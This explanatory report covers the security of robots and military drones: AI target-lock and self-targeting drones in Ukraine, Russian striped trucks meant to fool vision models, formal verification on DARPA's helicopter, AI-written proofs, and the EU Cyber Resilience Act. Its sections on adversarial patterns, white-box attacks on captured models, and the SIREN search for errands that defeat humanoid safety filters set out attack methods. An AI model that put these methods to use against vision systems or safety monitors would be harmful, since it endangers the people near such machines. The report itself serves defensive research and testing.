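The attackers claimed access to more than 47 terabytes of technical data, including documentation on drone production that they passed to Ukraine's armed forces. They said they had destroyed everything on the company's servers, including 10 terabytes of backups, and disabled its production and accounting software. By their account, the attack also locked the factory's doors, so employees had to leave through emergency exits.

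The report by Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, is based on BO Team's Telegram announcement and includes no confirmation from Gaskar. Some of the claims are more plausible than others. Criminals destroy backups in many ransomware attacks, and electronic locks often run on a company's ordinary network. But copying 47 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than four days, so the attackers either stayed undetected for some time or took only part of the data. The claims don't show how many drones Gaskar failed to deliver. When an attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks, the company itself confirmed the shutdown.

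### Finishing the flight without a pilot

Target lock lets a drone steer itself for the last part of its flight, so it does not need the control link when jamming is strongest. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone from Azhnyuk's company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it towards a car and selected the car on his monitor. Once the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick, and it flew to the moving car by itself. The drone can do this over the last 500 m.

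This kind of software typically looks for the marked object in each new camera image and measures its distance from the centre. If the object has moved to the right, the drone turns right until the object is centred again. This takes far less computing power than steering a self-driving car through traffic. The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder.

Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, based on reporting by The New York Times, describes a Ukrainian attack on a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses in the Kharkiv region. Russian jamming stopped two ordinary drones. The Ukrainian crew then launched a Bumblebee, made by a company run by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They lost contact with it too, but it kept flying and exploded against the building. Whether it hit anyone inside is unknown.

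CSIS found that autonomous guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones are often enough for a target that used to take eight or nine. The evidence for an improvement is convincing, but its size is uncertain, because some of the people CSIS interviewed make such drones, and units may save them for better pilots or easier targets. Target lock also helps when there is no jamming. For example, the American-made Hornet can lose its Starlink satellite connection in a steep dive.

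Fibre-optic cable solves the same problem without AI. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it that carries commands and video as light, so radio jammers cannot block them. In July 2025, Russian drones of this type were hitting anything in view in the city of Kostyantynivka, including civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Drones Are Dominating Every Corner of the War in Ukraine*. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, but the pilot can see the target until impact and can still turn the drone away.

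| Type of control | Who chooses the target | Effect of jamming the link | Can the pilot call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Pilot | The drone may crash, turn back or miss | Yes, while the link works |
| Fibre-optic cable | Pilot | None | Yes, while the cable holds |
| Target lock | Pilot | Little once the drone has locked on | Only while the link works |
| Self-targeting | Software, usually in an area people chose | None on a drone without a radio | Not without a radio |

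### How common is self-targeting?

Accounts from 2026 disagree about whether drones that choose their own targets are in use. The Decoder reported in April that, according to CSIS, no system on the Ukrainian battlefield could find, select and attack a target independently. But McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* dates Russia's first fully autonomous drone, the V2U, to early 2025. Ukrainian analysts found that V2Us from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication. This is strong evidence that no pilot steered them to their targets, though it doesn't rule out targets loaded before launch.

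In the best-documented case, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, people sent the drone towards the station, but its software selected the final point of attack. Developers had trained the software to recognize objects such as propane tanks. The drone struck an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below.

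Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group of about six drones, which supports this account. Ukrainian experts also found the same type of computer in other Russian drones. Those drones had no antennas for remote control, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which supports the account indirectly. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. McAuliffe does not dispute what the drone did, but describes it as only partly autonomous because people had picked the area.

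Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said it had tried one against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. McAuliffe is more doubtful that Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly used near Bakhmut acted autonomously, since other reports suggest their attacks were programmed in advance.

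Such drones are still a small part of the war. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with any kind of AI, about 0.5% of the roughly two million it produced. McAuliffe knows of no reliable numbers for later years, but use appears to be growing. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that these systems run on small computers costing about $100. Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's Air Force, says that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 can recognize and track targets, but that the extent of Russian AI use is hard to assess (Adevărul, *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*).

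Wreckage can mislead investigators. In March 2026 the Ukrainian publication Defense Express identified debris in central Kyiv as the remains of a Lancet drone with AI. Presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov replied that a Lancet's battery could not have carried it that far. He thought Russia had probably used other drones to drop the pieces as propaganda.

### Striped trucks and tyres on wings

A drone that recognizes targets by camera can also misidentify them. In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks with black and white stripes. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes experts who think the stripes are meant to confuse the AI in drones such as the Hornet. Todd Humphreys, whose team brought down the drone at White Sands, explains that a striped truck no longer looks like the trucks in the training images. A person can still easily recognize the truck. Ukraine would have to retrain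 the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. Russia could then change the pattern, and a truck with black and white swirls has already appeared.

Unlike the patches that researchers have tested on robots and road signs, which are calculated to exploit a particular model, the stripes only have to look unfamiliar. That makes them cheap, but their effect is much less predictable.

The effect of stripes on a truck depends on what the drone's AI is doing. If the software searches the road for trucks, stripes may prevent it from pointing one out to the pilot. Once the pilot has seen the truck and locked on, the drone only has to follow it, and bold stripes might make that easier. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* cites Defense Express, which expects little benefit because people still choose the targets and may not see the stripes through a thermal camera.

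No one has published figures on whether the paint works. Independent researchers located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May alone, so they might be able to compare strike rates for striped and plain trucks if someone counts how many of each were on the road.

If Ukraine trained its models to recognize anything that might be a truck in disguise, they would be harder to fool with paint but would put more civilians at risk. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, says that a model trained on military buses should not generalize to school buses.

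Russia had earlier laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognize a plane. Her statement suggests that the method works on some models, but it is not evidence that tyres have ever saved an aircraft from a missile. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition, again without published results.

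There is no public record of a weapon missing in combat because of an adversarial pattern, one calculated to fool its learned targeting model. Such an attack could easily go unnoticed, since the miss would look much like any other. Both armies would also have reason to keep a working pattern secret.

### Decoys

Decoys have been used for longer, but so far mainly to fool radar and its operators. Russia launches unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones alongside its armed ones. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly, so they look like armed drones on a radar screen (Maurin, 2026, *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*). Press reports have put their share at half of the drones in an attack.

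Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million, so the defender spends more than the attacker even when the missile hits. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone.

Maurin, who runs a company that develops decoys, also proposes using them to fool automated target recognition, but says he has not observed this effect. A decoy that works at first may fail once the enemy can train its models on confirmed examples, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian recognition models are already designed to spot decoys that fool people.

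### What a captured drone gives away

A self-targeting drone has to carry its model, so an enemy who recovers the drone also gets the model. The computers that Ukraine recovered after the Zaporizhzhia attack and from intact test drones had no encryption, so investigators could examine the terrain images Russia had loaded for navigation and the code that listed the types of objects to attack.

Defenders can use the list alone to decide what to disguise, but a copy of the model would be much more useful. They could test their disguises on it as often as they liked, or use white-box access to calculate a pattern that fools it, as researchers do with road signs. Nobody has reported that Ukraine has done this. Encryption would slow investigators down, but the drone has to contain the means to decrypt its model, the same difficulty Unitree had with its update files. A drone steered by a remote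 pilot reveals much less, because it doesn't contain the pilot's judgement.

### No way to call it back

Recognition software still makes many mistakes, according to the military analyst Rob Lee, whom UNN cites in *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). A pilot with a working link can stop an attack on the wrong target, but a drone without a radio will continue even if the people who launched it discover their mistake. As far as the evidence shows, the drone in Zaporizhzhia misrecognized nothing and killed people because it failed to fly around a building.

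Jamming can make a self-targeting drone more dangerous to the people below. Beskrestnov explains in a Financial Times report, carried by Vlasti.net on 3 December 2026, that a drone under interference normally continues to look for a target "as long as it has fuel". With a different program, it strikes anywhere. Secret's unit can keep a drone circling because its designers programmed it to turn back when it lost the signal, but interference over a city may leave a self-targeting drone searching among apartment buildings.

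Armies also have reason to be careful with autonomous drones for the sake of their own troops. A specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could develop an error along the way and threaten friendly troops as well as civilians. That risk may persuade commanders to keep pilots in control near the front, but it gives Russia little reason to do so over Kyiv, where it has no troops.

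## Software proved secure: DARPA's helicopter and the limits of proof

Most of the makers in these cases fixed their software after a break-in. HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, tried to keep flaws out from the start. Its researchers used formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program may do. According to Computerworld, the aircraft project cost US$18 million over four and a half years.

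### Why testing isn't enough

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need 585 years to try them all. A proof covers all of them at once because it is derived from the code itself.

Suppose a program copies a message of n bytes into a 64-byte space. If n is larger than 64, the excess overwrites nearby memory. This type of error gave Laflamme root access to Unitree's G1. To prove the copy safe, a developer has to show that n is at most 64 whenever the program reaches that line. If the program checks the length first, the proof covers every possible message. If it doesn't, the developer can't complete the proof, and the step they can't prove shows where the flaw is.

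### A quadcopter and a helicopter

HACMS used two aircraft. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that any researcher could work on a small quadcopter, while only Boeing's engineers had access to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

The programme began by having a red team, professional testers who play the attacker, attack the original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team easily hijacked the quadcopter and broke into the helicopter within an hour. Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes one attack on an unprotected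 quadcopter, in which the attackers got in through its video camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it to their own base.

A flaw in the camera was enough because nothing separated the camera's software from the keys. The researchers therefore started with a model of the whole system that listed every program and every permitted connection between them. They used it to check, for example, that no command could reach the flight controls without first passing through decryption. They rewrote much of the code in Ivory, a programming language that prevents most memory errors by leaving out the features that cause them. On the quadcopter, they replaced about 80,000 of 100,000 lines. A tool then generated the system's configuration from the model, so that the finished software had only the connections the model permitted.

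### What seL4's proof covers

On both aircraft, the computer that communicates with the ground ran seL4, a verified kernel that enforced those connections during flight. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which program may use which memory and devices. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does little else. It has only about 8,700 lines of C code, compared with millions in Linux.

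The main proof can be written as

B(kernel) ⊆ B(specification)

where B stands for all possible behaviours. Everything the kernel can do is something the specification allows. If the specification never lets a program write to memory without permission, the kernel never does either. Cofer and colleagues note that the proof extends to the binary, the compiled code that the processor runs. Further proofs cover confidentiality and integrity, so a program can neither read nor change another's data except through a permitted connection.

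seL4 represents permissions as capabilities. A capability is a record that allows one program to use one object in a certain way, and it is stored where programs can't alter it. The camera program might have capabilities for its own memory and for a channel that carries video to the radio. An attacker who takes over the program gets only those two capabilities. The attacker can't overwrite the encryption keys because the camera program has no capability for the memory that holds them.

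This also lets engineers keep old software that nobody could realistically verify. The quadcopter's camera software ran on Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 runs like any other program. An attacker with root access to that Linux system controlled only the virtual machine.

### What the red team tried

The red team had far more information than most real attackers, including the design documents, the source code and the results of the analysis. It spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter from outside and failed. The researchers then gave the team control of the camera's partition, but the team could not break out of it.

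They repeated the test in flight. In one attack, an infected device in a USB socket tried to spread from the data recorder to other software and disable the camera. In another, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The second attack was more serious because the camera is allowed to influence the flight. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the helicopter can circle a point on the ground that its camera has locked on to.

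Both attacks failed on the final version, although the attackers controlled the parts where they started. That is probably why Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) says they compromised some subsystems but not safe flight.

DARPA says it was confident enough to risk the lives of two test pilots. That somewhat overstates the danger, since the helicopter carried a safety pilot who could switch off the autonomous system, according to Cofer and colleagues. DARPA also says that nobody has hacked the system since, but few people have the opportunity to attack a military research helicopter. More people could try to hack the quadcopter on 6 August 2021, when DARPA took it to the DEF CON hacker conference. Gernot Heiser (2021), whose group developed seL4, reported that the hackers there also failed.

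The red team was more careful in its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote. The team found the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack", with no memory corruption or break in isolation in the verified parts. This is strong evidence because the testers had the source code and a foothold inside the system.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that software meets its specification. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized operator may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, so an attacker who steals the operator's identity can do the same. They also excluded jamming, which no software can prevent. They required the aircraft to carry out a fixed procedure when it loses contact, but an enemy can exploit that procedure even when the software executes it correctly. Ukrainian jammers could keep a verified drone circling too, if its specification required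 it to turn back when it lost contact.

The proof also depends on whatever lies outside it. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof, because its hardware required it. The researchers accepted this because only the computer running seL4 had contact with the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the software was also unverified. In another project, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in the support code needed to run a verified version of the compression library zlib.

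The proof assumes that the processor beneath the software works as documented, but real hardware sometimes doesn't. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that it changes the contents of neighbouring cells, which it has no permission to write to.

The table applies these limits to some of the earlier cases.

| Case | Could a proof have prevented it? |
|---|---|
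| Buffer overflow in the G1's Bluetooth program | Yes |
| Jeep's entertainment unit rewriting the chip that sent messages to the brakes | Yes, if the specification had forbidden it |
| DJI's servers giving one owner access to other people's vacuums | Yes, if the specification had included ownership |
| False GPS signals at White Sands | No, because the software correctly processed false data |
| Stickers on a stop sign | No, because nobody can define a stop sign exactly in terms of pixels |

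Certified robustness doesn't solve the stop sign problem, because it doesn't show that the vision model's original answer was right.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

For a long time, the work required limited formal verification to small, critical programs. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this because their mistakes do little harm when they write proofs. A small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects invalid proofs, and the model then tries again.

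Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) followed less than a year later. With Theorem, a company that specializes in verification, Anthropic used its Claude model to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

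The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on many generated inputs to find crashes. Each test already contains a simple specification, that the program should not crash. Claude turned the tests into statements about every possible input and wrote the proofs, which the checker Rocq verified. The proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

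Claude also found and patched bugs that years of testing had missed. According to RBC-Ukraine, one was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Random testing is unlikely to find such a bug.

The guarantee applies to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a mathematical model of Linux. Many robots use ARM processors and run many tasks at once, so their makers can't adopt these proofs as they are. The comparison with seL4 is also uneven, because seL4's developers had to specify everything the kernel should do, whereas "does not crash" is a much weaker property that came with the tests. A proof that a program doesn't crash would not have exposed a missing authorization check like DJI's.

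But AI can prove more than the absence of crashes. The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof that the messaging app Signal's compiled encryption library matches its specification. This proof does cover ARM processors. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines and flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

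As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification takes the most effort. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone still has to specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything users will do. If the specification is wrong, a proof checker will still accept a correct proof that the program meets it.

### A simple monitor over a learned controller

No one can write a full specification for a model that has learned to steer from examples. Engineers can instead put a simple program, called a monitor, between the model and the motors and verify the monitor. In Simplex, the classic version of this design, the model controls the machine as long as its commands pass the monitor's safety check. If they fail, a simpler controller takes over.

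For a wheeled warehouse robot, the monitor could brake whenever

d ≤ v × r + v² ÷ (2a)

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v the speed, r the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot has to start braking 1.2 m away. This takes a few lines of code, which engineers can verify without knowing anything about the model. The rule still holds if someone has planted a backdoor in the model or put a printed patch in front of its camera.

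The monitor needs a true value for d, so an attacker can defeat it by hiding an obstacle from the lidar. The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A wheeled robot can stop, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall on someone.

Safety filters for humanoids therefore adjust a movement instead of stopping it. At each moment the filter solves

minimize ‖u − u*‖² subject to dφ/dt ≤ −D

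where u* is the movement the controller wants and u is the one the robot makes. The number φ measures danger and rises above zero when the robot is too close to an obstacle. D is the escape rate, the speed at which the filter requires φ to fall. In words, the robot makes the movement closest to the one it wanted that still reduces the danger fast enough. Many filters apply this condition only near an obstacle.

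### How an errand defeats the filter

In their October 2026 paper, Bao and colleagues trace the collisions they caused with ordinary requests to the choice of D. If D is too small, the filter reacts correctly but too slowly, and a fast-moving arm hits the obstacle before it can turn away. If D is too large, the motors may be unable to do what the filter demands. A permitted movement exists only if

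C − D − L ≥ 0

where C is the fastest rate at which the motors can lower φ in the robot's present posture and L is the rate at which φ is rising by itself. If C is 5 and L is 1, the filter can demand at most 4.

C changes with posture, and an attacker can use an errand to change the posture. In one simulated case, the robot had to move its right arm past an obstacle in front of its chest. It succeeded until the researchers added a target to the right of the obstacle, from which the arm approached the obstacle too fast. Raising D stopped the attack at first, but when they raised it further, the attack worked again. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle switched between wrist and elbow, and the motors could not meet the demand.

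The researchers wrote a program called SIREN to find such errands. It simulates a candidate errand and keeps it if the robot can do the errand and the original task separately, but fails the original task after the errand. It then concentrates its search around the most promising candidates. A search of 125 trials took about an hour on average.

SIREN's errands made the robot fail in 65.5% of trials, compared with 35.2% for errands chosen at random. That is 1.86 times as many failures, although the paper's abstract says three times. The researchers had selected scenes where they knew an attack existed, so neither figure measures how common the problem is, and they say they can't estimate that. The random result is also worrying, because an innocent visitor to such a scene could cause a failure by accident.

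The tests on a real Unitree G1 used one scene for each of the seven filters, with a single fixed obstacle and only the robot's upper body moving. The researchers chose both the obstacle's position and the errand, which an attacker in a hospital ward usually couldn't do. They also assumed that the attacker knows the filter's exact settings, perhaps from taking apart an identical robot.

Their most practical fix is to forbid new errands once a task is on the schedule. This would make the robot less flexible, and an attacker could still plan around a task that happens at the same time every day, such as a medicine round. They also suggest a monitor that halts the robot when it hits something, but this acts only after contact and would need a new kind of emergency stop that doesn't make the robot fall. A full solution would have the filter look ahead and avoid postures with no safe way out, but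 no one yet knows how to guarantee this for a humanoid.

### Why robot makers leave SROS2 off

A filter doesn't help if an intruder can bypass it and send commands straight to the motors. If the owner of a ROS 2 robot hasn't turned on the security extension of its DDS middleware, anyone on the network may be able to do this, as on Unitree's Go2. The SROS2 tools for setting up this security give each program a secret key, a certificate and a signed list of permissions. The planner can then be allowed to publish movement commands, and the camera program only images.

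Mayoral-Vilches helped create SROS2 but, with colleagues, lists several published weaknesses in it. Deng and colleagues found vulnerabilities in its architecture. Sakib and colleagues showed that an attacker who tampers with the software supply chain can steal the stored keys and interfere with the control of a self-driving vehicle. With a stolen key, an intruder can send messages that look genuine. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues have proposed RIPS, an intrusion prevention system for ROS 2 that could add a second layer of protection.

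SROS2 is still worth using despite these weaknesses. To steal keys, an attacker must break into the robot or its supply chain, whereas an unsecured robot accepts commands from any laptop on its network.

Makers have more practical reasons. Encryption slows messages down, as Surve and colleagues found, and laboratories buy some robots so that they can send them their own commands. ROS 2 also leaves the protection off by default. Once it is on, every new program needs keys and permissions, and a mistake in them can stop two parts of the robot from communicating. Developers probably leave it off while they build a robot and then have little incentive to turn it on just before the robot goes on sale.

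### Testing military AI against attack

DARPA has also funded work on the learned models that proofs don't cover. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which began around 2020, developed defences against adversarial examples and free tools for testing those defences. One tool, Armory, runs standard attacks on a model and measures how much its performance drops.

Such tests mostly take place under controlled conditions. When DARPA described a newer programme, SABER, it wrote that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in military operations, and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield were "largely unknown". Russia has since painted stripes on its trucks, but no published results show whether this works. According to DARPA, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says there is no well-developed way to assess the AI systems that armed forces already use.

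SABER is meant to create a red team that can do this. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, the program will examine autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. The test vehicles are an off-road vehicle with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the team must consider several sensors at once, which few academic studies do. The team will also combine hacking specialists with specialists in physical attacks such as printed patterns.

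No results from SABER appear to be public. Its results will be harder to judge than those of HACMS, where the red team either escaped from the camera's partition or didn't. A vision model always makes some mistakes, so the testers have to measure how many more it makes under attack and whether the extra mistakes matter to the mission. DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows about each system, which matters because only some enemies will have captured one.

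## What the law requires of makers, and how many flaws are repaired

DARPA's helicopter was hard to hack because a government had paid for its security, but people who buy a robot vacuum or a factory arm depend on the maker to fix its flaws. By the best available count, about half of the published flaws in robots have a confirmed fix.

The count comes from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. On 2 December 2026, the group and the security firm VicOne, which helped it, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

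| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Of the flaws in AI software, 90% had a confirmed fix. Only 8 of the 1,134 records described attacks that require touching the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require existing access to the machine, such as a user account. The physical safety figure is the group's own judgement of what could happen, not a count of injuries.

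### What the repair rate leaves out

If the group's confirmations are correct, 49.8% is a minimum. A record without a confirmed fix may describe a flaw that is still open, one that the maker repaired quietly, or one that nobody has checked again. Laflamme, for example, has not tested Unitree's latest firmware for the G1. Repairs on a maker's servers are especially easy to miss because outsiders have no version number to check. The true share of repaired flaws could therefore be anywhere from half to nearly all.

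Some of the 40-percentage-point gap between robots and AI software probably reflects how visible repairs are rather than how diligent the makers are. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair in the public code, while robot firmware is usually secret.

The sample depends on what researchers choose to examine and publish. If one team added 20 unrepaired flaws in a single cheap robot, the repair rate would fall from 49.8% to 46.2%, even though no maker had become slower at repairs. Each record also counts once, whether the flaw affects a few laboratories or more than a million vacuums. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) reported that no known database contained more than a few dozen robot flaws. The larger number today is evidence that more people look for and collect such flaws, but not that robots have become less secure.

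The number of flaws counted as repaired also depends on the date of the count. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, Alias Robotics committed itself to publishing new flaws after 90 days, or sooner if the maker released a fix. Under a rule like this, a slow maker's flaws enter a database as unrepaired and stay that way until somebody updates the entry. The flaw in Shark's vacuums was repaired a week after it was published, and a count made during that week would have listed it as unrepaired.

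VicOne has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells robot makers help with new security laws. Its researchers also organize the Robotic Hacking Village, an event described on CTFtime. The database is open, so outsiders can at least check the individual records.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024 to make security and repair a legal duty. The act covers hardware and software that can exchange data with a device or network, including most robots that civilians buy. It also covers the maker's servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. The maker's phone app counts as part of the product, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026).

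A maker in China or the United States has the same duties as one in Germany if it sells in the EU. So does a company that puts its own name on someone else's robot. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* adds that importers must confirm that the maker has done its security checks and paperwork, and that importers and distributors must keep products that break the rules off the market.

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under the act's first annex, a maker may not sell a product with a known flaw that attackers could exploit. The product must have secure default settings, keep out unauthorized users and expose no more of itself to attack than necessary. The maker must also list the product's software components, give researchers an address for reporting flaws, and provide free security updates. Yarbo's shared root password would probably not meet these requirements.

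Makers must provide updates for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product has a shorter life. Factory control systems often run for 10 to 15 years and sometimes more than 20, according to HeadTopics' *止められないロボットをどう守るのか？*, a Japanese summary of an article on factory security. A maker that supported a robot arm for only five years would probably break the rule, and even a longer support period may end before the factory stops using the arm.

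Attackers keep trying old flaws. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler blocked 7.4 million malware transactions involving connected devices in the year to August 2026. They included attempts to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in a Linksys router. Command injection, the type of error behind UniPwn, was the most common technique. These are blocked attempts against Zscaler's customers, mostly aimed at routers and cameras, so they don't show how many attacks succeed or how often attackers target robots. But a robot that no longer gets updates would be exposed to the same kind of automated scanning.

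Makers of ordinary products check their own compliance. The act has stricter procedures for two classes of "important" products and for a small group of "critical" ones. Jones's *Cyber resilience reporting* lists security cameras, alarm systems and smart door locks among the important products. A robot vacuum is probably an ordinary product even if it has a camera, because its main function is cleaning. Makers of some important products may also check their own compliance if they follow approved European standards, but according to Mondaq's briefing, these standards are not yet available.

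Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities enforce the act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*. How strictly a maker has to comply may therefore depend on which country's authority investigates it.

The act exempts products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security, so it would not cover most of the purpose-built drones in Ukraine even if an EU company made them. The word "exclusively" limits this exemption, because many robots have both military and civilian buyers. The act also exempts medical devices and cars, which have their own rules.

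The exemption with the widest effect covers only products placed on the market before 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that these products are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Millions of robots already in homes and factories may therefore never be covered.

### Reporting within 24 hours

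The act's reporting rules already apply to those older products. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting and any severe security incident affecting a product. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

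Reports go to a national incident response team and usually also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. A collection of these reports would be valuable to a spy because it describes flaws that attackers are using, some of which have no fix. In December 2025 the Commission adopted more detailed rules on when a national team may delay sharing a report for security reasons.

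Makers also have to warn affected users. They can leave out technical details that would help other attackers, according to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*. The same briefing notes that the reporting duty continues after a product's support period ends, so a maker may have to report attacks on a robot it no longer has to update.

The 24-hour limit starts when a company becomes "aware", which in the Commission's view means that a prompt first assessment has made it reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw. The company doesn't need to know the cause or the attacker. If a customer reports on a Friday afternoon that unknown programs are running on several devices, a company that leaves the message until Monday may already be late. But if the message arrives on Saturday and nobody sees it, the 24 hours haven't started, which gives makers a small incentive not to check messages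 at weekends.

Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of the compliance company Copla, takes a stricter view in Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026). He advises makers to have someone on call at all times, and argues that a company knows about an attack as soon as a customer mentions it to a salesperson. This goes further than the Commission's guidance, and Copla's business depends on companies worrying about compliance. But he also makes the practical suggestion that makers list every version still in use, including firmware a customer installed in 2021 and never updated, because a maker can't warn customers it doesn't know about.

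Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, makers would not have had to report most of the robot flaws that researchers have published. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a flaw found through good-faith research is reportable only if there is also reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. The 2024 hijackings of Ecovacs vacuums would meet that test if they happened in the EU today, but as far as anyone knows, the flaws in Unitree's robots would not.

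Severe incidents are a broader category. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, they include events that could damage a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or could put malicious code into it, such as a break-in at its update server. The early warning must state whether the maker suspects a malicious act, which implies that an incident can be severe without one.

The act requires makers to send a warning within 24 hours but sets no fixed deadline for repairs, which they must make "without delay" and in proportion to the risk. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, so a maker that never produces either never reaches that deadline. A regulator could still fine the maker for failing to repair the flaw, but would first have to decide how long the repair should have taken.

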